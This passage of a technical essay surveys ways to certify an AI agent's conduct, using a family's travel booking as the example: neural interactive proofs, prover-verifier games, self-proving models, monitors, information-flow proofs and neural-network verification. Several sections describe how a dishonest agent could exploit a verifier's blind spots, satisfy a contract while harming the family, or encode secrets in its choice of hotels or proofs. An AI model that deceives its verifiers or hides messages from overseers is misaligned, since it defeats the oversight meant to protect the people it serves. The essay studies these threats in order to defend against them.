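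Their own version of the game, which they call a neural interactive proof, uses worst-case errors. If c is the verifier's highest chance of rejecting a true claim and s its highest chance of accepting a false one, then:

the verifier minimises c + s

the prover minimises c − s

After the verifier commits, the prover makes c as small and s as large as it can, so s measures how the verifier does against the most effective liar. A valid protocol needs c + s to be less than 1. If such a protocol exists, a verifier with a total of 1 or more could do better by switching to it, so it is not at an equilibrium. Hammond and Adam-Day prove that the valid protocols are exactly the approximate equilibria of this game, in which the verifier moves first.

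The difference between average and worst-case error matters because a dishonest agent can choose which claim to make. A verifier that always gets the same one of 1,000 claims wrong, and no others, has an average error of 0.1% and a worst-case error of 100%.

Nobody can measure a verifier's worst-case error over all possible claims from a finite set of examples. Hammond and Adam-Day give conditions under which a low average error is enough, including that similar claims have similar error rates and that near-worst cases are not too rare. Code is unlikely to meet the first condition, since changing a few characters can turn a correct program into a faulty one. Another option is to train an adversary to search for claims the verifier gets wrong. Hammond and Adam-Day's experiments used simpler training methods, so their theorem gives no assurance about the verifiers they trained.

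### Two experiments from 2024

The first experiment used 10,000 pairs of random graphs with 7 to 11 points each. The verifier had to decide whether the two graphs in a pair had the same structure, but its network was too shallow to settle every case alone. By questioning a deeper network, it learned to classify the pairs almost perfectly. Hammond and Adam-Day attribute this to a simple method in which the verifier picks a random point in one graph and asks the prover for a matching point in the other. A protocol in which the prover sends one message and the verifier can't ask anything brought no improvement. An ordinary program can compare graphs this small exactly, so the result mainly shows that a network can learn to ask useful questions.

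The second experiment is closer to the family's problem, because the verifier had to judge whether a Python program did what an English description asked. Hammond and Adam-Day took 4,877 problems from the APPS collection. For each one, they used a correct human-written solution and a copy into which GPT-4o-mini had inserted a subtle bug. Half of these bugs changed seven characters or fewer. GPT-4o, the prover, had instructions to argue that the program was correct even if it wasn't. GPT-4o-mini, the verifier, could question it before accepting or rejecting the program. Over eight rounds, Hammond and Adam-Day retrained both models on the conversations that had earned a reward.

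The two best protocols improved accuracy by about 11% over a verifier trained without a prover. One used a single prover, and the other used two provers that the verifier questioned separately. Debate, in which two provers argue for opposite answers, did less well, partly because its verifier rejected too many programs.

That 11% is weaker evidence of soundness than it seems. The best protocols stood out for wrongly rejecting fewer correct programs, which is an improvement in completeness. The comparison also favoured them because training had made the solo verifier too reluctant to accept programs. When Hammond and Adam-Day corrected for this, the solo verifier became much more accurate, while the average accuracy of the other protocols changed little. Both models are now old, so the figure doesn't indicate how well current ones would do.

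### Measuring what leaks

The prover's answers may reveal more than whether the program works. To limit this, Hammond and Adam-Day designed a zero-knowledge variant with two more networks. One is a dishonest verifier, trained to extract information from the prover. The other is a simulator, which receives only the claim and whether it is true, and is trained to produce the same conversations without the prover. Training penalises the prover for any difference between the real and simulated conversations.

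The difference is half the sum of the gaps between the prover's and the simulator's probabilities for each answer. If the prover answers "A" 70% of the time and "B" 30% of the time, while the simulator produces each half the time, the difference is (0.2 + 0.2)/2 = 0.2. A difference of zero would mean that nothing leaked.

On the graph task, measured leakage tended to fall as Hammond and Adam-Day gave the penalty more weight. This is a much weaker guarantee than cryptographic zero-knowledge, which covers every efficient verifier. If the trained snooper misses a revealing question that another verifier would ask, the measurement will understate the leakage. A prover can also avoid leaks by sending the same useless message every time, so the designers have to put validity ahead of secrecy.

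### Proofs that a weaker reader can follow

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen et al., 2024) tested whether this kind of training also helps people. The OpenAI team first rewarded a model only for getting school maths problems right. The model became more accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible. Contractors given 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

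The team then trained one model to play two roles. In the helpful role, it earned rewards for correct solutions that convinced a much smaller verifier, and in the sneaky role, for wrong solutions that convinced it. Before each round, the team retrained the verifier on a mixture that included solutions from earlier rounds. As training went on, the contractors judged the helpful solutions faster and more accurately, even though the training had used only the small verifier as a judge.

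Training worked with a verifier that had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power, but became unstable when the verifier was ten times smaller than that. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust, perhaps because the sneaky prover could predict its mistakes. Kirchner and colleagues caution that poorly chosen training settings might also explain these failures.

The model trained to be checkable solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for the one trained only to be correct, according to *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026). Kim and Lee avoid most of this loss of accuracy by dividing the work between a "solver", which finds the answer by any method, and a separate "translator", which turns the solution into a form that the verifier can check.

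In Kim and Lee's test, the solver was right 57.0% of the time, and the translated solutions were right 56.9% of the time. A single model trained to do both jobs was right 22.3% of the time. The test may overstate this gap, because the single model had no room to reason before writing its proof. Kim and Lee also used small, old models and didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check.

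Dividing the work between a solver and a translator suits an agency that wants to keep its agent's reasoning private, because the agent can write the argument after reaching its answer. But the translator has to keep the solver's answer even when it is wrong, so Kim and Lee penalise the translator for making wrong answers convincing.

### What remains of soundness

Soundness in an interactive proof must hold against every possible prover. Kirchner and colleagues want their verifier to resist only provers of the same kind as the helpful one, and they test this with a set of attacks that they call "far from complete".

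They trained new sneaky provers against each verifier in three different ways. After the first round of training, none of these attacks beat a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's computing power within 8,000 training steps. Two of the three attacks still beat a verifier ten times smaller until the fourth round. These results help estimate how much work an attack takes, but they don't prove that an attack is impossible.

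Repetition doesn't solve the problem either. It works in the classical graph protocol because each round uses a new coin toss, but a neural network with a blind spot may make the same mistake every time. To test for this, Hammond and Adam-Day ran ten conversations about each program and counted the programs that the verifier got wrong in all ten. If each verdict had an independent 30% chance of being wrong, this would happen to about six programs in a million. But after training, the solo verifier tended to be either always right or always wrong about a given program. Most of the protocols with provers left fewer programs that the verifier always got wrong, but a dishonest agent could use any one of them to get past repeated checks.

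An agency with a copy of the verifier could also try thousands of arguments in private and submit one that it accepts. A similar search is possible against Fiat–Shamir proofs, but the family can calculate how many extra rounds would make that search infeasible. They can't do this calculation for a learned verifier, because nobody knows its error probability.

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) state in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that a model can act as the checker in their protocol only if its chance of passing a false claim has a known upper limit for every strategy the prover might use. Good average performance doesn't establish that limit. Language models that judge answers are known to favour some because of their length or position, or because the judging model wrote them, and a prover could exploit any of these biases.

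They also report more recent simulations with language models as both prover and verifier, on two sets of difficult exam questions, GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam. For some pairs of models, answers the verifier accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest, but for other pairs they weren't. In two further tests, they instructed the prover to defend a wrong answer, and the verifier rejected most of these defences. Such a verifier could be useful as a reviewer, but an agent with a financial reason to cheat would concentrate on the cases the verifier misses.

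Hammond and Adam-Day write that their methods are far from ready to enforce safety in complex real-world applications, and that nobody should treat them as a guarantee.

### Training a better liar

Their second warning is that this training teaches a powerful model to mislead a weaker one, and the skill might carry over to people. Kirchner and colleagues found some evidence that it does, as the contractors were less likely to judge the sneaky solutions correctly in later rounds. The evidence is tentative because it comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

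Known answers provide some protection because they let developers reward the helpful prover only when it is right. In another experiment, Kirchner and colleagues rewarded a prover only for convincing the verifier. Its accuracy eventually fell below 20% as it learned to convince the verifier of wrong answers. They then retrained the verifier on these answers and repeated the process, and accuracy generally took longer to collapse in later rounds.

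But the requirements that most need a learned verifier often have no answer key, unlike school maths problems or programs with good tests. For the grandmother's hotel, the developers would have to train the verifier on people's opinions, and it could learn their mistakes too. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a verifier trained where answers are known might also work where they aren't, but they didn't test this.

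### Keeping the verifier fixed

A different approach is to train only the prover. A model's average accuracy doesn't guarantee that any particular answer is correct, so *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes "self-proving" models, which learn to prove each answer's correctness to a fixed verifier that is known to be sound.

They tested the idea on finding the greatest common divisor of two integers, the largest number that divides both. This is a convenient example because a short proof exists. For 30 and 42 the answer is 6, and a prover can support it with the equation:

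3 · 30 − 2 · 42 = 6

The verifier checks that 6 divides both 30 and 42 and that the equation is correct. Any number that divides both 30 and 42 must also divide the left-hand side, and therefore 6, so no common divisor is larger than 6. If the claimed answer is 12, the first check fails because 12 doesn't divide 30. If it is 3, no such equation exists, because adding and subtracting multiples of 30 and 42 always gives a multiple of 6.

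As Amit and colleagues explain, soundness then applies to every input and every model, including one trained to cheat. Only completeness depends on training, because a self-proving model proves most of its answers but not necessarily all.

This also answers much of the worry about persuasion. Lecture slides from MIT list two ways to train such a model, from transcripts of proofs and from the verifier's feedback. If the verifier is sound, a model trained to win its approval gains almost nothing by making false claims more persuasive, because the verifier rejects them however they are presented.

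Writing a fixed verifier requires a precise definition of a correct answer, so it can check the family's budget but not whether a hotel suits the grandmother. The family could use a learned verifier to judge the hotel and fixed rules to control the money and the passport. An agent that fooled the learned verifier could book an unsuitable hotel, but it still couldn't overspend or send the passport to a stranger.

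## Which properties a certificate can cover

A fixed, sound verifier can check that a booking fits the family's budget, but some conditions need a different kind of evidence, even when they are stated precisely. For example, the agency might promise to arrange the trip eventually, to keep the passport number out of its messages, or to treat two groups of customers alike. The kind of proof that shows the next booking fits the budget can't establish any of these.

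### Safety and liveness

"The agent never commits more than 2,000 EUR" is a *safety* property, which rules out something bad. If the agent breaks it, a particular booking takes the total over the limit, and nothing the agent does later can undo the violation. "The agent eventually books the trip" is a *liveness* property, which requires something good. Nobody can point to the moment when the agent breaks it, because even after a year without booking, the agent could still book the trip tomorrow.

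Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave exact definitions. They treat a run of a program as an endless sequence of states, in which a program that stops simply repeats its last state. A property P then divides runs into those that satisfy it and those that violate it:

- P is a safety property if, for every run that violates P, there is a step i such that every run with the same first i steps also violates P.
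- P is a liveness property if every unfinished run has some continuation that satisfies P.

They also proved that every property combines a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "Book three nights without exceeding 2,000 EUR" combines a spending limit (safety) with a requirement to eventually make the booking (liveness).

To prove the limit, the prover needs an invariant, as it does for a loop in proof-carrying code, and to prove the promise it needs a measure of progress that can't improve forever. Suppose the agency's booking program works through a list of 40 hotels and removes at least one in every round. The number left can't fall below zero, so the search ends within 40 rounds. This proves only that the search ends, since no proof about the program can guarantee that one of the hotels has a room.

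A deadline avoids much of this difficulty. "By day 30, the agent has arranged the trip or the family has its escrow back" is a safety property, because anyone can see at the end of day 30 whether it has failed. The travel contract takes roughly this form.

### What a monitor can enforce

Many security tools monitor a program as it runs and stop it when it is about to break a rule. Schneider (2000) proved in *Enforceable Security Policies* that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties. A monitor has to evaluate each run on its own. It has no information about later steps, so it has to stop a run that breaks the rule so far, even if the program was about to put things right. It also has to reject any bad run after a finite number of steps. Any policy that meets these three conditions is a safety property.

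In one of his examples, a customer has paid for a service. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything else until it has provided the service, but it can't make the seller provide it, because the seller can do nothing.

There are also safety properties that a monitor can't enforce. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait more than a certain number of seconds for a resource. The monitor can stop the program, but time keeps passing, so it can't prevent a violation. The Airlock, which holds the escrow, can meet its 30-day deadline because it can issue the refund itself as well as stop the agent. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, refines Schneider's result by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. The Airlock can only observe a hotel's charge to the family's account, so it has to count the maximum charge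 before it approves the booking.

A monitor observes only one run, up to the present, while a proof about a program's code can cover every run before the first one starts. Schneider therefore places theorem provers outside his limit, though he leaves open how much more they can enforce. They can at least prove that a program finishes and compare what it does in one situation with what it would do in another.

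A proof attached to a single action covers every outcome that the tool model permits, but not what the agent would have requested if its data had been different.

### Information flow

That comparison matters for secrets. Suppose the agency supplies a program that books rooms, and the family wants nothing the program sends to a hotel to depend on the passport number. The program contains these three lines:

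```
1  request = "low floor"
2  if passport_number is odd: request = "high floor"
3  send request to the hotel
```

No line of the program copies the passport number into the message, but a hotel that knows the program can tell from the message whether the number is odd. With 30 such messages, each based on a different yes-or-no test, the hotel could work out a nine-digit number.

A log of one run can't expose the leak. If the log contains the request "high floor", the program may have looked at the passport, or it may ask for a high floor every time. The difference appears only in a second run with another passport number. The condition is therefore about pairs of runs. With x for all the other inputs, including any random choices, it is:

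for all x, p and q: sent(x, p) = sent(x, q)

This means that changing the passport number from p to q never changes what the program sends to the hotel.

A method called *self-composition* turns this into an ordinary claim about one program. The prover writes the program out twice, with separate variables for each copy, and adds a check at the end:

```
request1 = "low floor"
if p is odd: request1 = "high floor"
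request2 = "low floor"
if q is odd: request2 = "high floor"
check that request1 = request2
```

One run of the doubled program represents two runs of the original, so "the check never fails" is a safety property. The prover can handle it with a verification condition, as in proof-carrying code. Here the proof is impossible because the check fails when p is 4417 and q is 4418. If line 2 instead tested whether the family had asked for a view, both copies would get the same answer and the proof would succeed.

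The doubled program can miss a leak if the original doesn't always finish. Suppose line 2 made the program run forever when the number was odd. The doubled program would then reach the check only when both numbers were even, and the check would never fail, but the hotel could infer from the missing message that the number was odd. So the prover must also show that the program always finishes. If the hotel can measure delays, the proof must treat the time of each message as part of what the program sends.

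Monitors can prevent leaks only by enforcing a stricter rule. Schneider's example is a rule that forbids a program from sending anything after it has read a file, which stops the leak but also blocks harmless messages. He warns that such a rule works only if it covers every way of sending a message, including obscure ones. The travel contract is stricter in a different way, since the agent never receives the contents of the passport.

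Blocking the wrong messages can even create a leak. Suppose a program picks "low floor" or "high floor" by tossing a coin, so its messages reveal nothing about the passport. If a monitor then stops every "high floor" message when the passport number is even, any "high floor" message that gets through reveals that the number is odd. By contrast, removing some of a program's possible runs can never make it violate a safety property that it already satisfies.

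The same method applies to the agency's commissions. "The choice of hotel doesn't depend on the commission" is also a condition on pairs of runs that differ only in the commission. If the booking program reads commissions from a table, the agency could prove that changing the table never changes the choice. This would rule out one improper influence without anybody defining a good motive, but it would not catch a programmer who hard-coded a preference for the Belvedere.

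### Why Rice's theorem doesn't rule out certificates

A theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953 implies that no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it has a given kind of behaviour, unless all programs have it or none do. This may seem to rule out certificates about a program's behaviour.

The budget shows why. For any calculation Q that spends nothing, we can build the program "run Q, then commit 2,400 EUR". This program breaks the budget exactly when Q finishes. A perfect budget checker could therefore determine whether any given calculation finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

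A certificate verifier avoids this problem because it only checks supplied proofs and never has to work out whether a program without a proof is safe.

Some safe programs will never have a certificate. If every safe program had a proof in some sound system, a computer could settle any case by running two searches side by side, one through all possible proofs and one through all possible runs of the program. If the program were safe, the first search would eventually find a proof. If not, the second would eventually find a run that overspends. Rice's theorem rules out such a perfect checker, so some safe programs must have no proof.

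In practice, the agency can usually avoid such programs by adding a run-time test for the budget, so the proof no longer depends on whether Q finishes.

### Claims about a neural network

A network with a fixed number of layers always finishes its calculation, so Rice's theorem doesn't prevent us from proving properties of a single pass through it. The difficulty is the amount of computation the proof requires, which depends on how many inputs the claim covers.

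The narrowest claims are about one input, such as "this model gave this hotel an 8". An inference proof can certify that claim, but the family can't use it to check the model's score for any other hotel.

A broader claim might be statistical. Suppose the agency uses a model to decide which customers may pay in instalments, and promises that approval rates for two groups differ by at most 5 percentage points. It commits to the model and to a set of 10,000 past applications, 5,000 from each group. If the model approves a applicants in the first group and b in the second, the condition is:

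|a − b| / 5,000 ≤ 0.05

Approval totals of 3,050 and 2,900 differ by 150 / 5,000, or 3 percentage points, so the claim is true. A zero-knowledge proof can show that the committed model produces these totals on the committed data, without revealing the model or any application.

The result depends heavily on who chose the data. An agency that picks its own applications can keep only those on which the model looks fair, so an auditor should supply them after the agency has committed to the model. Even if the applications are a random sample, the result has sampling error, so a measured difference of 3 points suggests a true difference between about 1 and 5 points. The family also needs evidence that the agency uses the same model for real customers. OATH, a 2024 system by Franzese and colleagues, combines a proof of fairness between groups with later checks on a sample of the answers that customers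 received.

FairProof (Yadav et al., 2024) certifies fairness for one customer at a time. Its certificate covers a region around the customer's data within which the decision stays the same, even if a protected characteristic such as sex changes. This is close to an information-flow condition, with sex in place of the passport number. The proof must cover infinitely many inputs, because the region includes every small variation in the customer's data.

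### Proving something about every input in a region

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives the general form of such a claim for a network Φ:

for every input x in X: Φ(x) is not in S

X is the region of inputs, and S is the set of forbidden outputs. A tiny network shows how a proof works. Its only operation, ReLU, leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero:

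y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

The claim is that y stays below 1.5 when x is between −1 and 1. Each of the two terms is between 0 and 1, so their sum is at most 2, but this bound is too loose to prove the claim because it allows both terms to be large at once. The prover can get a tighter bound by splitting the problem into two cases. The second term is 0 when x is at least 0, and the first term is 0 when x is at most 0. In both cases y is at most 1, which proves the claim.

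The certificate is a tree with two branches. For each branch, it lists the inequalities to combine and the numbers to multiply them by. In the first branch, the two terms, a and b, satisfy a ≤ 1 and b ≤ 0. Adding these inequalities gives a + b ≤ 1, which rules out a violation because a violation would need a + b ≥ 1.5. The checker only has to multiply, add and compare. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that the time per check is proportional to the size of the system of inequalities, and that the checker can use exact fractions to avoid rounding errors.

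Every ReLU can double the number of branches in a proof, so a network with 300 of them could in principle need 2³⁰⁰ branches, which is more than 10⁹⁰. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that even a small network can therefore need a very large proof. Good verification tools avoid most of the branches by calculating tighter bounds. Disproving a false claim is much simpler, because a single bad input is enough and anybody can run the network on it.

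### What the 2026 competition achieved

Researchers compare verification tools in an annual competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for 13 tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 claims in the main track, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples to 1,182. These are some of its results:

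| Network | Parameters | Claim | Proved | Refuted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Every point in a box around a sentence's variants gets the right label | 418 | 662 | 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu, for avoiding aircraft collisions | 13,000 | The advice meets safety rules over ranges of flight conditions | 139 | 47 | 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Changing each pixel by up to 1/255 of its range doesn't change the label | 123 | 0 | 200 |
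| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | Small changes to the pixels don't change the label | 139 | 38 | 200 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | Small changes to between one and all 150,528 pixel values don't change the label | 18 | 0 | 18 |

The people who proposed some of these tests removed the easy cases, so the percentages aren't general success rates. The results show that a network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to prove claims about it. The VGG16 network has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN proved every claim about it. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, contain operations that are much harder to bound than ReLU.

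When researchers first studied the ACAS Xu claims, checking one took anywhere from seconds to days, and some checks never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 claims with a limit of 116 seconds per claim.

The sentence classifiers come closest to the agency's message filter. One recognises when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot, and the other deals with medical questions. A larger language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the proof covers only the small classifier that takes these numbers as input. α,β-CROWN refuted 662 of these claims (61%), but the input that fools the classifier could be a list of 30 numbers that no real sentence produces.

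Some of the claims compare two runs, as information-flow properties do. For example, a network that estimates the size of a database query's result should never give a smaller estimate for a larger input. α,β-CROWN proved every claim in the set that includes these database claims, but it found a counterexample to every claim in a new set of 50 two-run claims about ACAS Xu.

### Why the tools need certificates too

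The competition doesn't require tools to supply proofs when they report that a claim is true. Ladner and colleagues call such proofs a longer-term goal. Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. One unfinished tool, Agate, gave 955 such answers, partly because of a late bug in the code that wrote out its counterexamples.

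A wrong claim of success is harder to catch, because the organisers can identify one only if another tool finds a counterexample. A tool called ACT reported proving all 200 claims about vision transformers, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. ACT may have a better method for these networks, or some of its results may be wrong, as ten were elsewhere. The organisers gave it full marks without a checkable proof, which would have settled the question.

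Proofs would also make it easier to rely on tools whose code nobody has examined closely. The runner-up, Vibecheck, was built with Claude Code in two months. It made no recorded errors, but a proof accepted by a small, trusted checker would be stronger evidence.

Only a handful of tools support proofs, according to *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025). The paper describes one that writes proofs in a standard format for an independent checker, and reports that the tool produced valid proofs in the vast majority of cases. Tools that give only statistical guarantees are further behind. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) states that certifying their results will require formal libraries for subjects such as probability theory.

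Rounding is a further complication because many tools model the network with exact real numbers, while the network runs on rounded ones. The competition checks counterexamples by running the network in one fixed software environment, and Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases could give different results in another.

### Language models

None of these results comes close to a guarantee about everything a language model might do. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies limits on how the first two layers of GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, distribute their attention among the words of a text. The limits apply to small changes to five sample inputs. They describe an intermediate step in the calculation and don't restrict what the model writes.

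A claim about every possible prompt is far harder to verify. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ prompts of just ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a sound verifier that can only query the model may, in the worst case, need about as many queries as there are prompts. A verifier that can see the weights might do better, but only if the set of prompts in the claim has enough structure that the verifier can reason about many of them at once.

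For now, a family that wants a guarantee about an agent built on a language model has to get it from the agent's actions or the ordinary software around it. The table lists the conditions from easiest to hardest to certify.

| Property | Example | Evidence needed | What the verifier learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource limits | Commitments never exceed 2,000 EUR | A proof that each action, or every run of a program, keeps the total within the limit | The recorded total stays within the limit; the individual prices can remain secret |
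| Access | Only the consulate receives the passport | A similar proof that covers every route by which the passport could leave | No route covered by the proof leads to anybody else |
| Information flow | Nothing sent to a hotel depends on the passport number | A proof about the code that compares pairs of runs, or evidence that the agent never had the number | The messages don't reveal the number; their timing might, unless the proof covers it |
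| Statistical conduct | Approval rates for two groups differ by at most 5 points | A proof about a committed model, on data that somebody independent chose | The claim is true for that data, and probably roughly true for similar customers |
| Consequences in the world | The family actually pays no more than 2,000 EUR | A proof about the records, and reasons to trust the payment provider and the descriptions of the tools | The family is protected if those outside parties and descriptions are reliable |
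| Honesty or intent | The agent recommended the hotel for the family's benefit | No formal statement captures the whole claim; tests, learned verifiers and inspection give partial evidence | A judgement with an unknown chance of error |

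## What a valid certificate leaves out

A sound proof system stops an agent from certifying a false claim, but a true claim doesn't guarantee a good outcome. The policy may omit something important, or the records it relies on may be wrong. A flaw in the checking software may also let a false claim pass.

### A trip that satisfies every clause

To earn its fee under the travel contract, the agency's agent must book a hotel for each of the three nights and obtain a visa. Suppose it makes these non-refundable bookings for a family of four:

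| Night | Town | Recorded rating | Beds | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lisbon | 8 | 2 | 600 EUR |
| 2 | Porto | 7 | 2 | 650 EUR |
| 3 | Faro | 9 | 2 | 700 EUR |

The agent also puts the wrong dates on the visa application, so the visa starts a week after the trip. The total is 1,950 EUR, every rating is high enough, and only the consulate has received the passport. The agent can prove that each booking is allowed and that it has met the goal, so the Airlock pays the agency. The family has spent 2,250 EUR, including the fee, on a trip it can't take. Ciliberto and colleagues give a simpler example, a contract that requires a flight and a hotel but lets their dates and destinations differ.

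A more capable agent may be better at finding harmful bookings that the policy allows. Suppose 10,000 combinations of bookings satisfy the contract and 50 of them are useless to the family. An agent that chose at random would pick a useless one 0.5% of the time. An agent that ranked all 10,000 by commission would pick a useless one every time if one of those 50 paid the most, which is plausible because hotels that families avoid have a strong reason to pay commissions.

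Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, connect this problem to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people optimise for it. They conclude that a policy may need to be more accurate when it constrains a system that plans well. The danger arises only if the agent's goal conflicts with the family's. A capable agent that shared the family's goal would be more likely to notice the wrong visa dates.

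The family can use capable AI too. Ciliberto and colleagues propose "formalizer" agents, which would draft clauses, explain them in ordinary language and search for outcomes that comply with the contract but that nobody wants. A formalizer that found the trip above might suggest adding:

every booked hotel is in Lisbon and sleeps 4, and the visa covers every day of the trip

Dalrymple and colleagues similarly suggest that AI could criticise proposed policies and find cases where two versions give different answers. Nobody has yet shown how well this works for contracts like the family's. The formalizer must also find every serious omission, which is harder than finding the single one a dishonest agent needs.

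The family can rely less on foresight by making mistakes reversible. For example, the contract could allow only bookings with free cancellation until the family has approved the whole itinerary. Someone then has to review the trip once rather than check every booking.

### When the records don't match the world

Even a well-chosen policy protects the family only if the Airlock's records are accurate. Ciliberto and colleagues write s for the recorded state and w for the real situation. They write ρ(w, s) if s is a valid description of w, C(s) if the record satisfies the contract, and Safe(w) if the family has the protection it wants. Accepted proofs keep C(s) true. The assumptions of fidelity and adequacy, which connect the record to the world, can then be written as:

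- *Fidelity:* ρ(w, s) remains true as the world and the record change.
- *Adequacy:* if ρ(w, s) and C(s) are both true, then Safe(w) is true.

Similar conditions apply to the goal. Suppose a hotel confirms a room on day 5 and cancels it on day 20 because it has overbooked. On day 21, the agent claims its fee.

Whether the record is wrong depends on what "booked" means. If it means the hotel issued a confirmation on day 5, the record is still true, but adequacy fails because an old confirmation doesn't mean the family has a room. If it means the hotel is holding a room now, the record became false on day 20, so fidelity fails. The second meaning is more useful to the family, but it requires the hotel to keep the room or report the cancellation before the Airlock pays.

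Ciliberto and colleagues arrange assumptions like these in a tree, which runs from the overall guarantee down to facts about particular services. The parties then decide how to deal with each assumption, and may combine several of these methods:

| Method | Example for the hotel room |
|---|---|
| Proof | The booking software provably files each confirmation under the right request |
| Assigned responsibility | The hotel undertakes to hold the room and answers for it if it doesn't |
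| Mitigation | The Airlock checks with the hotel again just before it pays the fee |
| Accepted risk | The family knows that the hotel could close suddenly, and goes ahead anyway |

The parties can also use the tree to see which guarantees depended on a rule that has changed, such as a payment company's rule about who can issue instructions.

Making the hotel responsible doesn't ensure that it will hold the room for the family. A contract could refund them automatically from reserved funds, but Ciliberto and colleagues point out that an automatic remedy needs the same analysis as any other tool. For example, a false cancellation report might trigger a refund that nobody owes.

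When nobody can prove that a description is accurate, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest including the doubt in the guarantee. Suppose a model of the world is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps. If a plan is provably safe according to the model, the chance that it is safe in reality is at least:

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With a 1% chance of error at each of 20 tool calls, this gives about 82%. With a 0.1% chance, it gives about 98%.

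These figures could badly mislead the family if ε came from past error rates, because a dishonest agent can choose its steps. If one tool description in 100 omits a fee, an agent that profits from the fee will use that tool as often as it can. Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend monitors that check a model's assumptions during operation and switch to a safer mode if an assumption fails. For example, the Airlock could stop all new bookings as soon as a hotel charged more than the recorded maximum.

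### Errors in the checking software

A badly written policy mainly harms the people who rely on it, but a flaw in a proof system can affect everyone who uses the system. They may not notice the flaw, because a certificate for a false claim can look exactly like a valid one.

Many zkVMs rely on a test called FRI, which checks that committed data is close to a low-degree polynomial. The simplest version repeatedly folds the data to half its length, so about a million values need 20 folds to become one. Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026) warn in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* that a bug in one round of folding can silently corrupt every proof the zkVM produces.

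The proof system's design can also be flawed, even if the code follows it. In 2025, cryptographers showed that some proof systems that use Fiat–Shamir can accept false claims, although the interactive proofs behind them are sound. The usual security analysis had not ruled this out because it assumes that the hash function's outputs are random.

The best reply is to verify the proof systems themselves. ArkLib, a library for writing security proofs that Lean can check, contains formal versions of sum-check, FRI and Fiat–Shamir, according to Lean's project page, *ArkLib*. Lean's checks can catch gaps in an argument, but they can't validate its assumptions. For example, a formal proof that treats the hash function as perfectly random could still miss the 2025 problem.

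Most production systems are written in Rust, so someone must also show that the Rust code matches the mathematics. Klaus and colleagues translate the code into Lean, state what it should do, and prove that it does, partly with AI. They applied this method to eight components from Plonky3 (a toolkit for building proof systems) and the zkVM RISC Zero, including arithmetic, folding, and the check that a piece of data belongs to a commitment.

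In February 2026, an AI prover called Aleph completed proofs of two theorems about the Plonky3 function that sets how far to fold the data in each round. The result has to stay within three limits: a fixed maximum, the distance to the final size, and the distance to the point where the next batch of data joins. The theorems cover only the first two limits, and the second theorem applies only when no more data is due to join. A faulty version that exceeded the third limit could still satisfy both theorems.

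People still had to find the loop invariants and choose what to prove. The translation from Rust to Lean can also introduce errors. Klaus and colleagues cite an independent analysis that found differences between some Rust programs and the output of Hax, one of the translation tools, so they used Hax only on simple kinds of code that it translates reliably. Their method also doesn't cover "unsafe" Rust, which bypasses some of the language's memory protections. Even correct code depends on the hardware that runs it, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the hardware's physical behaviour.

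In the meantime, a cautious family could demand two certificates from different proof systems. If each system had at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of an exploitable flaw, and the flaws were independent, the chance that both were flawed would be at most 1 in a million. But independence is hard to achieve. Klaus and colleagues describe RISC Zero and SP1 as both relying on arithmetic from Plonky3, so a single bug there might affect both. Two certificates also wouldn't protect against a mistake in the policy itself.

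### Harm that the policy doesn't mention

Suppose the booking tool lets the agent add a note for the hotel. The contract protects the passport but not the family's address or travel dates, so the agent could use the note to reveal when their house will be empty. Isolating the agent doesn't prevent this, because the note goes through an approved tool. A better policy would replace the free-text note with a short menu of requests, such as "late arrival" or "extra bed".

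An agent can also send information through its choice of permitted actions. Suppose it knows the family's monthly income from the visa application, and eight hotels in the same chain meet the conditions. Each enquiry can go to any of the eight, so four enquiries can encode any of 8⁴ = 4,096 messages. That is enough to reveal an income of up to 40,950 EUR to the nearest 10 EUR. Each enquiry looks ordinary, but someone at the chain who knows the code can read the message.

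The policy could require that the choice of hotel doesn't depend on income, but nobody can currently prove this about a large language model. Letting a separate program fill in the visa application is more practical, because the agent then never sees the income. Alternatively, a small program could remove the choice by contacting every hotel that meets the conditions. The proofs in the shared log can also carry hidden messages, because a claim usually has many valid proofs and the agent chooses which to submit. The Airlock could prevent this by keeping the proofs private unless there's a dispute.

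Some harms come from a sequence of actions that are individually harmless. The family might allow the agent to give a luggage courier its address, and later its travel dates. Together, these tell the courier when the house will be empty. A policy can prevent this if the Airlock records what each company has received:

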